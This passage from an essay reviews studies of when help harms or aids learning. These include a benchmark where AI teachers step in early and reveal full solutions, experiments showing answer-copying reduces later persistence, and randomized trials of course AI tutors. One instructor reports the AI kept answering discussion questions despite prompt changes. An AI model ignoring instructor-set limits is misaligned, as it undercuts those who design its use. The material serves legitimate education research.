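When the teachers knew the outcome, only 1.2% of messages turned a right answer into a wrong one, and the net gain rose from 20 to 30 points per 100 messages. That comparison favours the informed teachers because they spoke almost only to students who were failing, while the paper's figures imply that nearly four in ten of the uninformed teachers' messages went to students who would have succeeded. Among the students who were failing, the uninformed teachers rescued roughly two in five, and the informed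 teachers about a third. Speaking early and often isn't a bad policy if only the current answer matters.

The messages often gave away the answer. Teo and colleagues tested this by making the student answer right after reading the message, with no further reasoning. On code problems the net gain rose from 17 to 24 points, so the student did better when it copied the answer than when it kept reasoning. On brain teasers the gain was about the same either way. The student benefited from further reasoning only in mathematics.

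To show whether it had learned anything, the student attempted 300 new problems that needed the same skills. It first saw an old problem, the teacher's message and its own revised solution. Compared with starting fresh, its accuracy fell by 2 points in mathematics and 4 in code, and rose by 4 on brain teasers, but none of these changes was significant.

This last result is weak evidence about teaching. The student model doesn't change between problems, and its "lesson" is only extra text to read before the next one. Seeing its own old attempt, with no teacher involved, didn't help it either, so perhaps nothing in this set-up could have. A simulated student also can't get bored, lose confidence or come to expect rescue, the effects people worry about most. The simulation does measure the teacher well, because the teacher's choice depends only on the text in front of it.

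Fifty people played the teacher for comparison, half in each condition. Each read the student's reasoning on six of 30 brain teasers. Those who didn't know the outcome stepped in 74% of the time, after 74% of the reasoning. On the same teasers, the models stepped in 94% of the time, after 24% of the reasoning. The models revealed the full solution in 14.2% of their messages, while people did so in 5.4%.

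On the six teasers that the student had solved, people who knew the outcome still stepped in 40% of the time, while the models never did. A third of those messages were praise or confirmation, and others pointed out a bad step on the way to a right answer. These messages count as false alarms under the definition used so far, but a teacher who wants the student to do well on later problems has good reason to send them.

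The people may have waited partly because they had to stop and type a message, which takes a model no effort. About half had never taught, but those who had taught behaved much the same.

The four teachers date from around the end of 2025, and newer models may be more patient. The set-up may matter as much as the model. In the MindHelper test with people in simulated homes, GPT-5.4 made the opposite mistake and almost never stepped in. It had to notice a problem in a long stretch of ordinary behaviour, whereas in INT-BENCH it would have been told that it was an expert teacher with one message to send.

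### When the helper has gone

Studies of children better show how too much help affects someone who can get discouraged. In *Children Persist Less When Adults Take Over* (2021), Leonard and colleagues had an adult sit with four- and five-year-olds while they tried a hard puzzle. The adult took over and finished the puzzle for some children, and taught others how to continue. When the children then faced a different challenge alone, those whose puzzle the adult had finished gave up sooner. One short session can't show how years of this affect a child, but the children were randomly assigned to their groups, so the adult's behaviour caused the difference.

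Parents may take over because they don't think of the task as a lesson. In *Pointing Out Learning Opportunities Reduces Overparenting*, Shachnai and colleagues found that parents took over about half as much after hearing that getting dressed was a chance for their child to learn. These parents could already see that the child was struggling, but they needed a reminder that the child's learning was also a goal.

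Taking over can also fail to teach the task. VanLehn (2007) describes a 1975 study in which Wood and Middleton watched adults teach young children to assemble a puzzle. Children learned most from adults who gave them just enough information for the next move. Three of the adults mostly put the whole puzzle together and then asked the child to do the same, which Wood and Middleton called "disastrous".

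Adults seem to react to easy answers in a similar way. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three experiments with 1,222 people recruited online. Half or slightly more worked on a series of problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar. It had the solutions, so they could get one by typing "answer?". The others worked alone. The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and everyone did three more problems unaided. They could skip any problem, and there was no penalty for getting one wrong.

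| Experiment | Solved unaided, after AI help | Solved unaided, no earlier help | Skipped, after AI help | Skipped, no earlier help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, repeated | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment exaggerates the effect. The researchers left out people who couldn't solve at least three practice problems, but weak students in the AI group could pass by copying. In the second experiment, the researchers chose people by an unaided test beforehand, and the gap in solving fell from 17 points to 6. The difference in skipping was then small enough to be due to chance, though it was clear again in the reading experiment.

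How people used the AI may matter more than whether they had it. In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group reported asking mainly for answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or explanations solved 76%, about the same as people who had worked alone. The three groups had done equally well on the test beforehand. But the AI users chose how to use it, so those who asked for hints may have done better because they cared more about fractions.

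The simplest explanation is that people who copied answers had practised less. Liu and colleagues suggest two others. People who get used to answers in seconds may find ordinary effort slow and unpleasant, and people who never work alone don't find out what they can do. The experiments can't distinguish between the three explanations. They also lasted only about 15 minutes and tested people immediately afterwards, so the effect might wear off by the next morning or build up over months of daily use.

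### AI tutors in real courses

Trials in schools and universities last longer, but most let students use an AI tutor when they like. These trials measure the effect of access to help without testing whether the tutor can tell who is failing.

The most worrying result comes from *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, by Liu, Sweet and colleagues. In a trial of 2,379 students and 30 instructors at a large American university, they randomly gave some classes a tutor built into the course. Among classes taking the same course, those with the tutor had final grades 0.37 standard deviations lower, which is like an average student dropping to about the 36th percentile. Across all courses the drop was 0.29 standard deviations, with weaker evidence. Students whose parents hadn't been to university seem to have lost more.

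Participation in the course's online system fell much further, by 0.90 standard deviations. That suggests a different problem from the one in INT-BENCH. Skipping the exercises and discussions that the tutor seemed to replace may have hurt students more than any bad explanations.

A month later, *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) reported gains of about the same size among 7,200 students in 55 classes, mostly in applied science and mathematics. Instructors designed their own AI tools, such as practice tutors, coaches that reply with questions, and simulated business partners to interview. Scores on exams taken without AI rose by 0.26 standard deviations when the researchers compared classes and by 0.32 when they compared students. Participation didn't change noticeably.

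Most of these instructors made students attempt a problem and explain their reasoning before the AI would give an answer. The trial was too small to compare one design with another, so it can't show whether that rule produced the gains. The instructors had also volunteered and spent time thinking about where their own students get stuck. One of them reported that no change to the prompt would stop the AI from answering the discussion questions.

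Elsewhere the gains have been smaller, often because students hardly use the tutor. *One Click Away* followed 18 middle schools in Tennessee for two years, where students used the Khan Academy website with an AI tutor set to coach them instead of giving answers. Their mathematics scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, about as much as practice on the site achieves without the AI. In *Access is Not Enough*, Robinson, Gormley and colleagues (2026) gave young children an AI reading tutor to use either alone or with a human tutor in the room. The human's presence made the children engage more with the AI tutor.

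### When early help is better

Withholding help also harms some learners, such as students who keep practising in a computer tutor without making progress. More of the same struggle is unlikely to teach them much, and may convince them that they are bad at mathematics.

Even capable students can do worse when they have to wait for help. Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, had 334 university students study a text for an exam and paid them for good answers. Some had only the text, some had to read by themselves before they could use an AI tutor, and some could use the tutor from the start. Students with a tutor scored 0.23 standard deviations higher than those without. Those who had it from the start scored 0.21 standard deviations higher than those who had to wait, contrary to what the assistance dilemma might suggest.

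This can be consistent with the approach of the instructors who made students try first. By attempting a problem before seeing the answer, a student practises what she will have to do in the exam. But if she misunderstands the second page of a text and can't ask about it, she may just read the next ten pages badly. Explaining that page leaves her plenty of thinking to do, whereas giving her the answer to a problem may leave her none.

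People also tend not to ask for help when they need it, which is a reason for a helper to watch for signs of difficulty. Liu, Karoui and colleagues (2026), in *Sensing What Surveys Miss*, note that often fewer than one in ten people filling in an online survey use the explanations on offer, and that a hard question can tire them and worsen their later answers. Their system measured sweat and mouse movements to detect when someone was struggling, then offered an explanation. With help timed this way, 32 participants answered 62% of factual questions correctly, compared with 41% in the comparison conditions. The share of difficult moments the system missed fell from 50.9% to 22.9%.

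Unlike the course trials, this experiment tests the detection of failure, but it measured answers people gave while help was available. The HelpNeed trial is still the best evidence that well-timed help can improve what people do later on their own. Students in that trial who had received automatic hints were faster once the hints stopped. The hints pointed to a next step and left the student to work out how to reach it.

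So the amount of help seems to matter less than what it leaves the learner to do. People did worse afterwards when the helper finished the puzzle, supplied the answer or replaced the exercises. They did as well or better when they got a hint, an explanation or a question and then had to carry on. The exception is a learner who can't carry on, who may need a full solution to get started. To tell whether a learner is stuck or just slow, a helper has to watch for longer than GPT-5.2 did.

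None of this matters if the actor has no second goal. The woman with the suitcase wants to catch a plane, so the man on the bench should just tell her the platform. If she has moved to the city and will take this train every week, he could show her how to read the departure board instead, unless the train leaves in three minutes.
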